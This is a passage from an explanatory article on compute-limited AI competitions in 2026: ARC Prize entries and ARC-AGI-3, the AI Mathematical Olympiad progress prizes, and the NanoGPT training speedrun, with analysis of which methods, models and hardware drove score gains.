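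Deleting a quarter of the experts did no measurable damage, and the apparent improvement from 78 to 87 could easily be chance. Deleting more did cause damage unless the list combined the two criteria.

With the last list in the table, 38% of the programs the model wrote did not compile, a side effect that tests on grids alone also missed. Nguyen and Trinh then restored eight experts per layer, mostly ones the model uses when writing code, and the share fell to 5%.

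The resulting model, with 296 experts per layer and some of the cached data stored at lower precision, had 3.6 times as much cache as the full model and could run 56 attempts at once. Pruning saved memory rather than arithmetic. Deleting experts barely changed the time each step took, but the model wrote more tokens per second because it could work on more puzzles in parallel.

### Agents that test their own programs

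In Frieder's entry, several agents work on a puzzle independently. An agent here is a language model in a loop with software that runs its code and returns the results. Each agent writes a program meant to turn input grids into output grids, runs it on the demonstrations, and changes it if the output is wrong. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects the solutions and revises the candidate answers.

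In the puzzle shown earlier, where a row of a single colour turns into 5s and a mixed row into 0s, an agent might first guess that a row turns into 5s when its two ends match. A program based on that guess would turn the row 2 9 2 into 5s, but the demonstration has 0s, so the agent would know the guess was wrong. A program can also pass every demonstration and still be wrong. For example, one that compared only the first two cells would pass all three rows of that puzzle's example but fail on a row such as 4 4 7.

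Nguyen and Trinh measured how reliable such a check is by having another model, Qwen3.8-27B, write a program after each answer. Programs that reproduced every demonstration also gave the right answer to the test input 73% to 78% of the time, far above the model's overall accuracy. In one test, the programs took up only 4.5% of the tokens.

Frieder's team also had to make the agents fast enough. A simple server would reprocess the entire conversation each time an agent ran code and resumed reasoning, so the team changed the server to keep the agent's state between steps and moved part of the stored history to ordinary memory. It also trained a small draft model on the agents' earlier work. The draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, which is quicker than generating them one by one. One of the selected submissions used weights that the team had trained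 further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. Frieder attributes the score to the combination of all these choices.

### Sixty-two thousand tokens per test input

A winning entry gives little indication of how much each technique contributed. Nguyen and Trinh provide better evidence on this, because they made 189 runs on the semi-private tasks and recorded what changed between the main ones. Much of their work used Qwen3.8-27B, whose 27 billion parameters are all active for every token. On the contest's chips it writes about 490 tokens per second, and the 240 hidden tasks have an estimated 1.43 test inputs each:

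490 tokens per second × 43,200 seconds ≈ 21.2 million tokens

240 tasks × 1.43 ≈ 343 test inputs

21.2 million ÷ 343 ≈ 62,000 tokens per test input

The model is permitted two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens each, so it could use 128,000 tokens, twice the budget. When Nguyen and Trinh ran it that way, it scored 26.81. With 88,000 tokens per attempt, it scored 18.89 because time ran out before it had answered many of the inputs. On the public tasks, with no time limit, it scored 49.86 using two attempts of 64,000 tokens.

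Cutting the reasoning short doesn't solve the problem. The model was right in only 14 of 168 attempts (8%) when the software stopped it at 64,000 tokens and forced it to answer. Attempts that finished on their own were right 42% to 86% of the time, depending on their length. Part of this difference must be because harder puzzles take longer, but using 64,000 tokens to get a forced answer was clearly inefficient.

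The score then rose in these steps:

| Configuration of Qwen3.8-27B | Semi-private score |
|---|---|
| Original model, two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens | 26.81 |
| Fine-tuned model, two attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 28.19 |
| Reasoning and answer in a single request, faster decoding | 33.61 |
| A program after each answer | 37.22 |
| Four-bit weights for much of the network, extra repair attempts | 36.25 |
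| First attempt of up to 48,000 tokens | 37.08 |
| First attempt of up to 56,000 tokens, started on every input before any second attempt | 44.03 |

Fine-tuning accounts for little of the gain. Nguyen and Trinh trained the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions. With equal token limits, the fine-tuned model solved 63 of 172 public inputs and the original solved 57, a difference that could be due to chance. The remaining 15.84 points came from changes to the inference procedure, which is how the software runs a finished model.

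Each row is a single run, and scores from repeated runs of NVARC's model have a standard deviation of about two points. The total gain is much too large to be noise, but if Qwen3.8-27B is as variable as NVARC's model, the only individual gains that clearly exceed the noise are the 5.4 points from the single request and the 7.0 points from the final schedule.

These changes seem to have recovered performance lost to the time limit rather than made the model more capable. ARC Prize measured the original model at 42.36 on the same tasks without the limit, at $0.45 per task, about twice the contest's allowance. More training could also lower the score. A version trained on a larger dataset, about a quarter of which was solutions by other AI models, scored 29.03 under the configuration that had given 44.03.

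Nguyen and Trinh did not fine-tune Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. With all its experts, the model scored 25.00. Pruning it to 384 experts per layer raised the score to 32.64, and pruning to 288 and fixing a fault that restarted long attempts raised it to 44.17. A 296-expert version with a clearer prompt and a better schedule scored 53.33. Letting the model test a program up to twice before answering raised the score to 54.44, and the best later run scored 56.67. Most of these steps changed several things at once, so it is uncertain how much each change contributed.

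The program-testing tool may have added very little. In a twelve-hour rehearsal on public tasks, the model scored 60.47 with the tool and 59.88 without it. Allowing longer reasoning probably mattered more. At 48,000 tokens per attempt, the unpruned model and the fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B each got 29 of 164 attempts right. At 96,000 tokens, the unpruned model solved 26 of 82 inputs on average, while Qwen3.8-27B solved 13.

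The larger model also used fewer operations. In its rehearsal it generated about 495 tokens per second, nearly the same as Qwen3.8-27B, but with 6 billion active parameters instead of 27 billion. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a full session takes about 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP, compared with 1.1 × 10^18 for the smaller model. The best run scored 12.6 points more with less than a quarter of the operations. Limits on chips and hours cap the number of operations, but memory was the tighter constraint for this model.

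### Newer models or better methods

Nguyen and Trinh also continued work on NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model, which gives an idea of how far the 2025 approach could go. Further training on 1,920 real puzzles, with better scheduling, raised the released version's average on the semi-private tasks from 28.96 to 33.06. They also generated 95,993 synthetic puzzles, but no model trained on synthetic puzzles beat the one trained only on real puzzles. NVARC had already learned from millions of synthetic examples, so this may mean only that adding more no longer helped.

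The older approach gained about four points, while the best runs with the two Qwen3.8 models scored 15 and 28 points above its starting level. Those models came from outside the contest, but they needed a lot of work on inference before they were useful within its limits.

Frieder's team scored 87.22%, another 30 points higher, with the same base model, chips and hidden tasks. The team trained the model further and gave its agents much more freedom to write and revise code, whereas Nguyen and Trinh allowed two checks. Measuring how much the training and the agents each contributed to the 30 points would require an experiment that changes only one of them.

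Ten months earlier, no system had reached that score at any price. The top score on *ARC-AGI-2*'s verified leaderboard in February 2026 was 72.9% on the semi-private tasks, at $38.99 per task, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which describes the solver that achieved it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task. Frieder's entry ran within an allowance of about $0.20 per task, roughly an eightieth of GPT-5.2 Pro's price and less than a hundredth of the top solver's. Its score is the highest of the team's submissions, so it slightly overstates the entry's performance, but by less than its 14-point lead over February's top score.

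### Entries that brought in little or no pretraining

Some entrants didn't use a large pretrained model. One trained a 76-million-parameter network from scratch and scored 35.69% on the live leaderboard, according to Paktechstan's report on the ARC Prize results. That is higher than any of Nguyen and Trinh's runs with NVARC's model, which is about fifty times as large. It is also well above the 4% to 11% that the from-scratch networks of 2025 scored on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

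The result is good evidence that methods for small networks improved in 2026. It is less clear how little outside compute the network needed. "From scratch" means that the weights started at random, but the training puzzles could still have come from a large language model, as NVARC's did. The network also scored more than 50 points below Frieder's entry on the same leaderboard.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program that contains no neural network. AlexNot searches for a short, human-readable program that reproduces the demonstrations with few errors, on the theory that the shortest accurate description of the demonstrations is likely to be the real rule. It uses an evolutionary search, repeatedly varying its candidate programs and keeping the better ones, guided by hand-written pattern detectors.

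AlexNot scores 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks, the equivalent of solving 16 out of 120. It uses 30 seconds of processor time per task, which Case and Danger price at $0.000035, over 5,000 times less than NVARC's $0.20. They call the score comparable to those of the top three teams of 2025, but those teams were tested on private tasks, while developers can study the public ones. MindsAI's third-place score of 12.64% was therefore probably the stronger result.

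The program finishes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on the contest hardware, so Case and Danger used the remaining time to run NVARC's model. The combination scored 31.53% on the live leaderboard, only 2.6 points above the average for NVARC's model alone. That gap is not much more than one standard deviation between runs, so it is weak evidence that AlexNot solves some puzzles the neural network misses, though it may well do so.

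AlexNot used no pretraining, but Case and Danger built their own understanding of the puzzles into its detectors, much as Liao and Gu had built symmetries into CompressARC. This knowledge required almost no compute, though it brought AlexNot only a small part of the way to solving the puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the earlier puzzles with small games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number taken by people who have never seen the game. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently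 as those people did.

Contest entries run offline for nine hours on one RTX PRO 6000, a newer chip with as much memory as the four L4s combined. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Fields Model came second. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for this track.

Frieder's team also entered this contest and reached 75.56% on its live leaderboard. The team's agents make a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules. They write confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to files, which remain available when the conversation grows too long for the model to hold. Unlike the test-time training that won in 2024 and 2025, this approach does not change the model's weights in response to the games, so all learning during a session takes place in the text and the files.

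Tufa Labs had already won a prize at the contest's midyear milestone with a simpler agent, which ran Qwen 3.6 27B, wrote code and discarded its oldest messages to make room for new ones. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools lowered the score and that better base models raised it.

The best commercial models improved even faster. They had 0.51% when the benchmark came out. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Paktechstan reports the December figures:

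| Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Provider's own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A harness is the software that shows the model each new grid, stores its notes and carries out its moves. ARC Prize uses the same harness for all providers. In July, according to The Decoder, this meant that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action. OpenAI tested the model with software that kept the reasoning and summarised older text, and argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official score had measured the set-up as much as the model. ARC Prize replied that a common harness without provider-specific settings is the fair way to compare models.

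Zeng and colleagues found an even larger effect. Their harness has the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. It scored 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But these were public games, and the researchers used a stronger model or setting to replay any game that scored below 80, then kept the better result.

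The standard harness is too strict on commercial models for a fair comparison with contest entries, because contestants can write whatever harness suits their model. Tufa Labs' 72.56% is above GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra is 27 points ahead when it uses its provider's adapter. The test sets also differ, since ARC Prize ranks contestants on private games and normally tests commercial models on semi-private ones.

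The winning entry scored ten points more than GPT-6 Astra and cost far less to run. ARC Prize paid $26,000 to test GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in September. Nine hours on the contest's chip cost $18, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. Even if the real rental price is several times higher, the winning entry cost well under a hundredth as much as GPT-6 Astra, after allowing for OpenAI's profit margin.

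## The AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes: capped and uncapped systems on the same problems

Differences in test sets and software make most comparisons between ARC entries and commercial models imprecise. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) offers a more direct comparison, because in 2025 its organisers tested an OpenAI model on problems that contestants had faced under a compute cap.

The trading firm XTX Markets set up the prize and promises $5 million to the first AI that reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main world contest for school students. Until then, it awards smaller progress prizes. Mathematicians write new problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory for each round, so entrants can't find the solutions online. Every answer is a whole number (between 0 and 99,999 in the third round), so a computer can mark it and a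 program is unlikely to guess it. Entries run offline on Kaggle with open models, and winners must publish their code, data and model weights. One set of 50 problems determines the live leaderboard and another 50 decide the prizes. The largest progress prize goes to the first team to score 47 on both sets.

### The three progress prizes

| Round | Hardware and time | Most FLOP possible | Leading result |
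|---|---|---|---|
| First (2024) | Two T4s or one P100, nine hours | 4 × 10^18 | Numina, 29 of 50 |
| Second (2025) | Four L4s, five hours | 9 × 10^18 | NemoSkills, 34 of 50 |
| Third (2026) | One H100, five hours | 1.8 × 10^19 | 46 of 50 on the live leaderboard in April |

Team Numina won the first prize out of 1,161 teams in July 2024, according to the press release *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. It started with DeepSeekMath, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on written solutions and then on solutions that mix reasoning with Python code. The second kind, called tool-integrated reasoning, has the model run short programs as it works. For example, the model can count the whole numbers below 10,000 whose digits add up to 20 by writing a loop that checks them all and returns 633. Numina's entry made 48 attempts at each problem and submitted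 the most common answer.

The second round moved up to national olympiad level, according to the announcement Rute (2024) shared in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*. NemoSkills, a team of NVIDIA employees, won it with a version of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model twice the size of Numina's. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes training data of 540,000 problems, with 3.2 million long written solutions and 1.7 million that also use code. Larger open models, mainly DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions. By imitating them, the smaller model learned to reason at length but could still make several attempts in the time allowed. A small draft model, like the one in Frieder's ARC entry, made it a further 1.8 times faster. The team's score on the public problems stopped improving in the final days, but according to NVIDIA, the entry then ranked first on the hidden problems.

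*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the third round had problems up to IMO level and drew over 4,000 teams. Many teams used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. The model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active per token, and *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts its performance close to that of o4-mini, a commercial model from earlier that year. Entries built on open models had already reached 38 out of 50 by 1 December 2025, according to the forum thread *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025).

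The top leaderboard score in April was 46, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026). *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026), a talk by an entrant from Sakana AI, reports that nobody reached 47. NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026) credits Shuhei Kobayakawa with the third-best solution, but neither NII nor Nakago names the winner. Nakago's team finished on 41.5, according to a teammate in *SOTAのさらに先へ* (Yoshihara, 2026). Half points were possible because the organisers ran each final submission twice and averaged the scores.

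### Turning a fixed token budget into accuracy

Nitarach entered the third round with gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI released it, and averaged 39.3 over 21 runs. Even with its weights quantized, the model takes up about 75 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, leaving about 5 for the working memory of eight simultaneous attempts of up to 65,536 tokens each. After start-up and a safety margin, the program has 17,100 seconds, or 342 per problem.

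It stops early when four attempts agree, since in a simple vote the other four could at best tie. For each new problem it divides the time left by the number of problems left, so any time it saves on an easy problem goes to the later ones. It also gives confident attempts more weight:

vote weight = 1 + 1 / (entropy + 0.1)

Entropy here measures how widely the model spread its probability across possible next tokens. An attempt with an entropy of 0.4 gets a weight of 3, and one with 0.9 gets a weight of 2.

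Voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to be the final one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%. If ties are settled by a coin toss, the right answer wins 71% of the time with eight votes and about 87% with 32. If the percentages are reversed, voting lowers the chance of success from 40% to 29% with eight votes and about 13% with 32. Voting works fairly well in mathematics because wrong answers often differ from one another, so the right one can win with well under half the votes.

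Yoshihara's team measured the effect on 285 problems collected for the purpose. The original gpt-oss-120b, with code, was right in 72.6% of single attempts and 77.9% of eight-way votes. If it had had a 72.6% chance of being right on every problem, at least five of the eight attempts would have been right 85% of the time. The real gain was much smaller because problems vary in difficulty. On many, the model is almost always right, so there is nothing to gain, and on others its most common answer is wrong.

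The model got at least one of sixteen attempts right on 92.3% of the problems. On about one problem in seven, then, the model could find the answer but the vote did not select it. Nakago describes olympiad problems of this kind as easy to guess and hard to verify. The NemoSkills team had developed a method called GenSelect, in which a model compares several solutions and picks the best. Yoshihara's team thought this could raise the score by up to eight points, but the results varied too much. Feeding several full attempts back to the model for a combined answer looked even better, but used too much memory. The team did not use either method in its submission.

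Extra votes also leave less time for each attempt. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with eight attempts per problem but scored 26 with 32 shorter attempts. Speed is therefore important. A draft model cut the time Yoshihara's team needed for 50 test problems from 342 minutes, which was over the five-hour limit, to 253.

Nitarach tried to get more out of eight votes by giving the attempts different instructions, such as working backwards or starting with small cases. The idea was to make their errors less alike. If N attempts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

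N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6. But an equal mix of four strategies scored 38, and no other mix clearly beat the average of 39.3. Nitarach's explanation is that random sampling already makes the errors independent, and the evidence offered is an estimated correlation below zero on every problem. That evidence is empty. With N attempts, the formula used for the estimate reduces to −1/(N − 1) however many of them were right, so it gives −0.143 for any eight attempts. The scores alone still count against the mixed instructions, though with a standard deviation of 1.7 between identical runs, they can't rule out a gain of a point or so.

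### o3 on the second contest's problems

In March 2025, a preview of OpenAI's o3 attempted the second round's problems at several levels of compute. According to Nitarach, the evaluation showed that commercial models could solve all 50 with enough compute. The best open-source entry on Kaggle scored 34.

The gap of 16 problems reflects both OpenAI's stronger model and its larger compute budget. A larger budget alone would probably not have closed it. On ARC-AGI-1, 172 times as much compute raised the o3 preview's score by only 12 points, and in Yoshihara's tests, going from one attempt to eight added about five points. The perfect score "with enough compute" is also the best result of the evaluation, so it is weak evidence of how o3 would have done in five hours on four L4s.

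The organisers later published a similar test of gpt-oss-120b on the third round's hidden problems, which were harder. Nitarach reports that with 20 attempts per problem, at least one was right on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, and with 100 attempts, on about 49. These figures are not directly comparable with o3's, because they count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, while a contestant has to choose one. But they show that within about a year, an open model that fits on a single chip could find the answers to nearly all of a harder set. The capped entries still lacked mainly a way to recognise those answers and the time to use it.

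### Better models, more hardware and better methods

The scores rose from 29 to 34 and then to the mid-forties while the problems became harder, so they understate the improvement. Hardware directly explains little of that improvement. At the chips' top 16-bit speeds, the maximum number of operations roughly doubled from each round to the next. Yoshihara's team gained about 5 percentage points, equivalent to two or three problems out of 50, by voting over eight attempts instead of making one, which is three doublings of compute. By that measure, moving from the four L4s to the H100 added about one problem, perhaps somewhat more because the H100 also reads weights from memory faster.

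The H100 has less memory than four L4s, so it did not make room for a larger model. The weights of gpt-oss-120b would have fit on the second round's hardware, though the model would have run more slowly. Entrants in that round didn't use it because OpenAI had not released it yet.

The base model seems to be the main cause of the jump in the third round. Without further training, gpt-oss-120b averaged five problems more than NemoSkills' specially trained model had scored on an easier set. With the same hardware and number of attempts, it beat gpt-oss-20b by 8.3 problems, far more than any change of instructions achieved. However, Štefánik and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, among the three highest-ranked in the third round, which would mean that a small model could also do very well with the right methods.

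By then, contestants' own training added little. Yoshihara's team trained gpt-oss-120b for ten passes on 22,287 solutions by stronger open models. Accuracy fell at first and ended less than a percentage point above its starting level, at 73.4% for single attempts and 78.6% with voting. Reinforcement learning did about as well. Both methods made the model more consistent but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. The ten passes covered 10.4 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual formula, roughly 18 times the maximum for a contest session.

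The winners' own training mattered far more in the first two rounds, because they started with models that did not already tend to reason at length or run code. Much of their training data came from larger models' solutions. By the third round, OpenAI had already done this kind of training, using compute that the contest did not count.

Luck also affects the top of the table. Nitarach puts the chance that an unchanged entry scores 42 or more at 5.6% per run, so 42 submissions give about a 91% chance of at least one such score. A 46 would be nearly four standard deviations above the average and would occur in about one run in 25,000, but thousands of teams made repeated submissions. Nakago argues that the prizes favoured risky entries for this reason. In his illustration, if 200 teams submit an entry with widely varying results, four of them reach 45, and a steadier entry with a higher average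 has almost no chance of beating them all.

### Proofs, the IMO and research mathematics

A correct whole-number answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Štefánik and colleagues turned olympiad problems into templates whose numbers they can change, with a short program that computes the new answer. Some of the altered problems systematically mislead strong models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Qwen and Gemini. In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest in which experts grade full proofs of six IMO-style problems. Entrants may use only models from families whose developers publish everything about them.

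The IMO itself also grades proofs, awarding up to seven points for each of six problems. Systems with no compute cap have improved quickly at it. Google's system solved four problems in 2024 and took up to three days. In 2025, Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that a model from the Chinese company RedNote achieved the first perfect score by an AI in July 2026. According to GMA Network, the companies had a fixed time to answer the problems, which they received after the students had finished.

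NVIDIA's open system scored 30 in 2026, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the system used 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 GPU-hours, or 800 GPU-hours per problem. An entry in the third AIMO round has a tenth of a GPU-hour per problem. This 8,000-fold difference is remarkable even though proofs take more work than numerical answers.

It may also have been far more than the result required. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 30 on the same problems for 12 cents, about 1/140 of what Claude Fable 5 cost. Cline, a software company, ran this experiment itself, whereas the IMO's organisers graded NVIDIA's proofs, so the two scores of 30 may not be comparable.

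A model that does well on one kind of olympiad task may do less well on another. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter open model that solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems by repeatedly writing, checking and revising its proofs. But on the problems from the third AIMO round, gpt-oss-120b outperformed it at every number of attempts from one to 100.

By late 2026 AI could solve mathematics problems much harder than those in olympiads. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof. In October OpenAI published an internal model's new results on open problems, which it describes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* counts 722 papers in that release. By early December Levent Alpöge, a mathematician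 at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis is about the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

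## The NanoGPT speedrun and other contests that limit training

In the ARC Prize and the Mathematical Olympiad, contestants made their largest recent gains by using models that companies had trained outside the compute cap. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun can't do this, because every entry starts from random weights and the model's training is timed.

The contest grew out of a script that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published in May 2024. The script took 45 minutes to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 to the target loss of 3.28. The researcher Keller Jordan turned this task into a race. Contestants can change the network's design, the code, and the optimizer (the rule that converts errors into weight changes), but the main track limits a model to about 124 million active parameters per token.

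Identical runs differ slightly in time and final loss, and some machines are faster than others. A contestant therefore reruns the old record alongside the new entry, and the maintainer subtracts the difference from the official time. In a 2026 example given by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the official record was 86.10 seconds. The contestant's machine took 86.74 seconds to reproduce it and 86.22 seconds with the new changes, so the record fell by 0.52 seconds to 85.58.

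### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, which METR counts as a 31-fold speedup. Most of the speedup came by January 2025, when the record was about three minutes. Over the next 15 months, no single entry cut the time by more than 8%, and most cut it by less than 2%.

Two later entries broke that pattern. The list of records in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) shows one entry cutting the time from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds. That entry combined 8-bit arithmetic, a shallower network, new optimizers and a table with 84.6 million rows for short sequences of tokens. On 28 October 2026, Herman Brunborg announced a time of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the original script.

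Eight H100s can perform at most about 10^17 8-bit operations in 6.7 seconds without sparsity. The standard script needs 7.4 × 10^18 operations, so the GPU compute needed to reach the target has fallen by a factor of at least 70. This estimate excludes the work done by the machine's CPUs, which matters a great deal for the latest record.

### Muon, attention windows and n-gram hints

For each weight matrix in a network, training produces a matrix G of suggested changes. An ordinary optimizer smooths G over several steps and subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. In G, a few directions are usually far stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update mostly moves the weights along those.

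Muon, the optimizer that arrived with the contest's third record, evens out the strengths before it changes the weights. It divides G by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats one calculation several times, with X starting as the rescaled G:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each round turns every singular value x into ax + bx³ + cx⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged. The code in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* includes a version with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5. Here a singular value of 1 stays at 1, while one of 0.1 becomes 0.20, 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00 over five rounds, so the weaker direction ends up as strong as the other. The usual explanation for the benefit is that weak directions carry rarer patterns, which the network would otherwise learn slowly. The method needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly, so it is much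 faster than computing the singular values directly.

The values don't have to be evened out exactly. A more aggressive set of coefficients leaves them between about 0.7 and 1.1 after six rounds, yet still trains models well. In one of Prime Intellect's experiments, the AI model Kimi K3 searched for coefficients that brought every value to within 0.1% of 1. The training run that used them ended with a loss of 3.2890, against 3.2868 for the less precise version. The extra precision did not lower the loss, and the small difference between the runs could be chance.

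Muon is the best evidence that a small contest can produce something useful at large scale. According to METR, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese open-weight models, adopted it.

Limiting attention windows reduces the work more directly. In an attention layer, each token gathers information from earlier tokens, and the farther back it looks, the more computation it takes. By late 2025, tokens in eight of the record entry's ten attention layers could look back only 128 positions at the start of training, and those in the other two could look back 384. The windows widen during training and again for the final test. This presumably loses little because a network learns short-range patterns first. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* credits the scheme with saving about 4 seconds. The scheme doesn't depend on the model being small, and it should help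 more with longer texts.

Brunborg's n-gram hints are much less likely to carry over, at least at full strength. The CPUs have little to do while the GPUs train the model, so Brunborg used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text, listing which tokens followed each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens). The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that occur one to five times in those 37 billion tokens, such as a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, the hints reduce the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. This means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 83% to 97%, up from 1% to 3%. Most of the total gain, however, comes from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

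In 6.7 seconds, a 124-million-parameter model can train on at most about 140 million tokens, so it has hardly seen most of these phrases. A frontier model trains on trillions of tokens and has already learned the common ones, so a table would add far less. A milder version of the idea may still carry over, as in the lookup tables of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but it would be surprising if anyone saved five-sixths of the cost of training a large model this way.

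The record is also now a flawed measure, because its target is an average loss of 3.28 over all the test text. If one model does much better than another on repeated phrases and both average 3.28, the first must do worse on everything else. Brunborg's model is therefore probably worse at predicting unfamiliar text than the GPT-2 copy that took 45 minutes, even though both meet the target.

### Where the ideas came from

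In April 2026, METR classified the 77 records by origin, with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent:

| Origin of the main idea | Combined speedup | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7× | The FlashAttention 3 library |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0× | Skip connections from an image-processing network |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6× | Muon |

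The three factors multiply to about 32, which matches the overall 31-fold speedup apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, where successive speedups add together, imported ideas account for a little over half of the total and invented ones for about a seventh.

Muon was the only invention among the first twenty records, which spanned eight months. In the others, contestants brought a plain script up to date with published research. One contestant gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool whose developers had already done the difficult part. From January 2025, when contestants had run out of existing techniques that were easy to adopt, a third of the records were inventions, though each one saved less time.

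METR also rated how obvious each idea was, and found that shallow and moderate ones accounted for about 21-fold of the speedup. The labels are subjective and many records bundle several changes, so the exact factors aren't very reliable. They are also out of date, because they leave out Brunborg's entry, which alone gave a sixfold speedup, nearly as much as all the imported ideas together. That entry uses n-gram tables, an old technique in language modelling, so METR would probably class it as an adaptation.

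A 31-fold gain in 22 months is more than sixfold a year. That would be a badly misleading estimate of algorithmic progress, because so much of the gain was catching up. The original GPT-2 is a better starting point.

### Progress since the original GPT-2

Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach have each used the speedrun to estimate how much more efficiently developers can train a GPT-2-level model than OpenAI did in 2019. METR notes that they agree on the number of operations (FLOP) needed, which fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that compounds to a factor of between 27 and 41.

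Gundlach's figure is 1.61 a year for a fixed dataset, and allowing for progress in data raises it to about 2.2. Everyone in the speedrun trains on the same text, so the speedrun cannot measure progress in data. The adjustment comes from Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2. His copy of the small model matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, after training on fewer than ten billion tokens. OpenAI may have used about a hundred billion, though it published little about its training. OpenAI probably went over the same text many times, which wastes compute, so some of the tenfold saving comes from using data better rather than from better data. Some may also be specific to HellaSwag.

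Whitfill finds a total speedup of 707-fold, and Gundlach finds a total cost reduction of about 75-fold. The difference lies mostly in throughput, the number of operations a chip completes per second. Whitfill's figure is how much faster modern code trains the model on the same hardware, so it includes the gains from 16-bit arithmetic and from FlashAttention, which computes attention with less traffic to and from memory. Dividing each total by the shared fall in FLOP leaves a throughput factor of 17 to 26 for Whitfill and about 2 to 3 for Gundlach.

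Gundlach compared the original cost of training GPT-2 with the cost now, after allowing for cheaper chips. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on Google's TPUs, which were already good at 16-bit arithmetic, and this may be why the comparison attributes so little improvement to software. The estimate for software is probably too low, because Gundlach's allowance for cheaper chips, about tenfold, uses the advertised H100 speed, which assumes sparsity. At the speed without sparsity, the allowance is only five- or sixfold, which roughly doubles the improvement attributed to software. This narrows the gap with Whitfill but doesn't close it.

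A similar doubt applies to the recent past. Gundlach attributes nearly all of the speedrun's gains to fewer operations and only a factor of 1.1 to throughput. Yet *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 28 seconds of savings from late 2025, of which 9 came from engineering, such as loading data while the GPUs are busy. A later entry that moved more of the arithmetic to 8 bits, among other changes, cut the time by another 8%.

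The roughly 30-fold fall in operations matters for a legal threshold written in FLOP, while the gain in throughput matters for controls on chips. METR later blurred this distinction by describing the 700-fold figure as a fall in compute.

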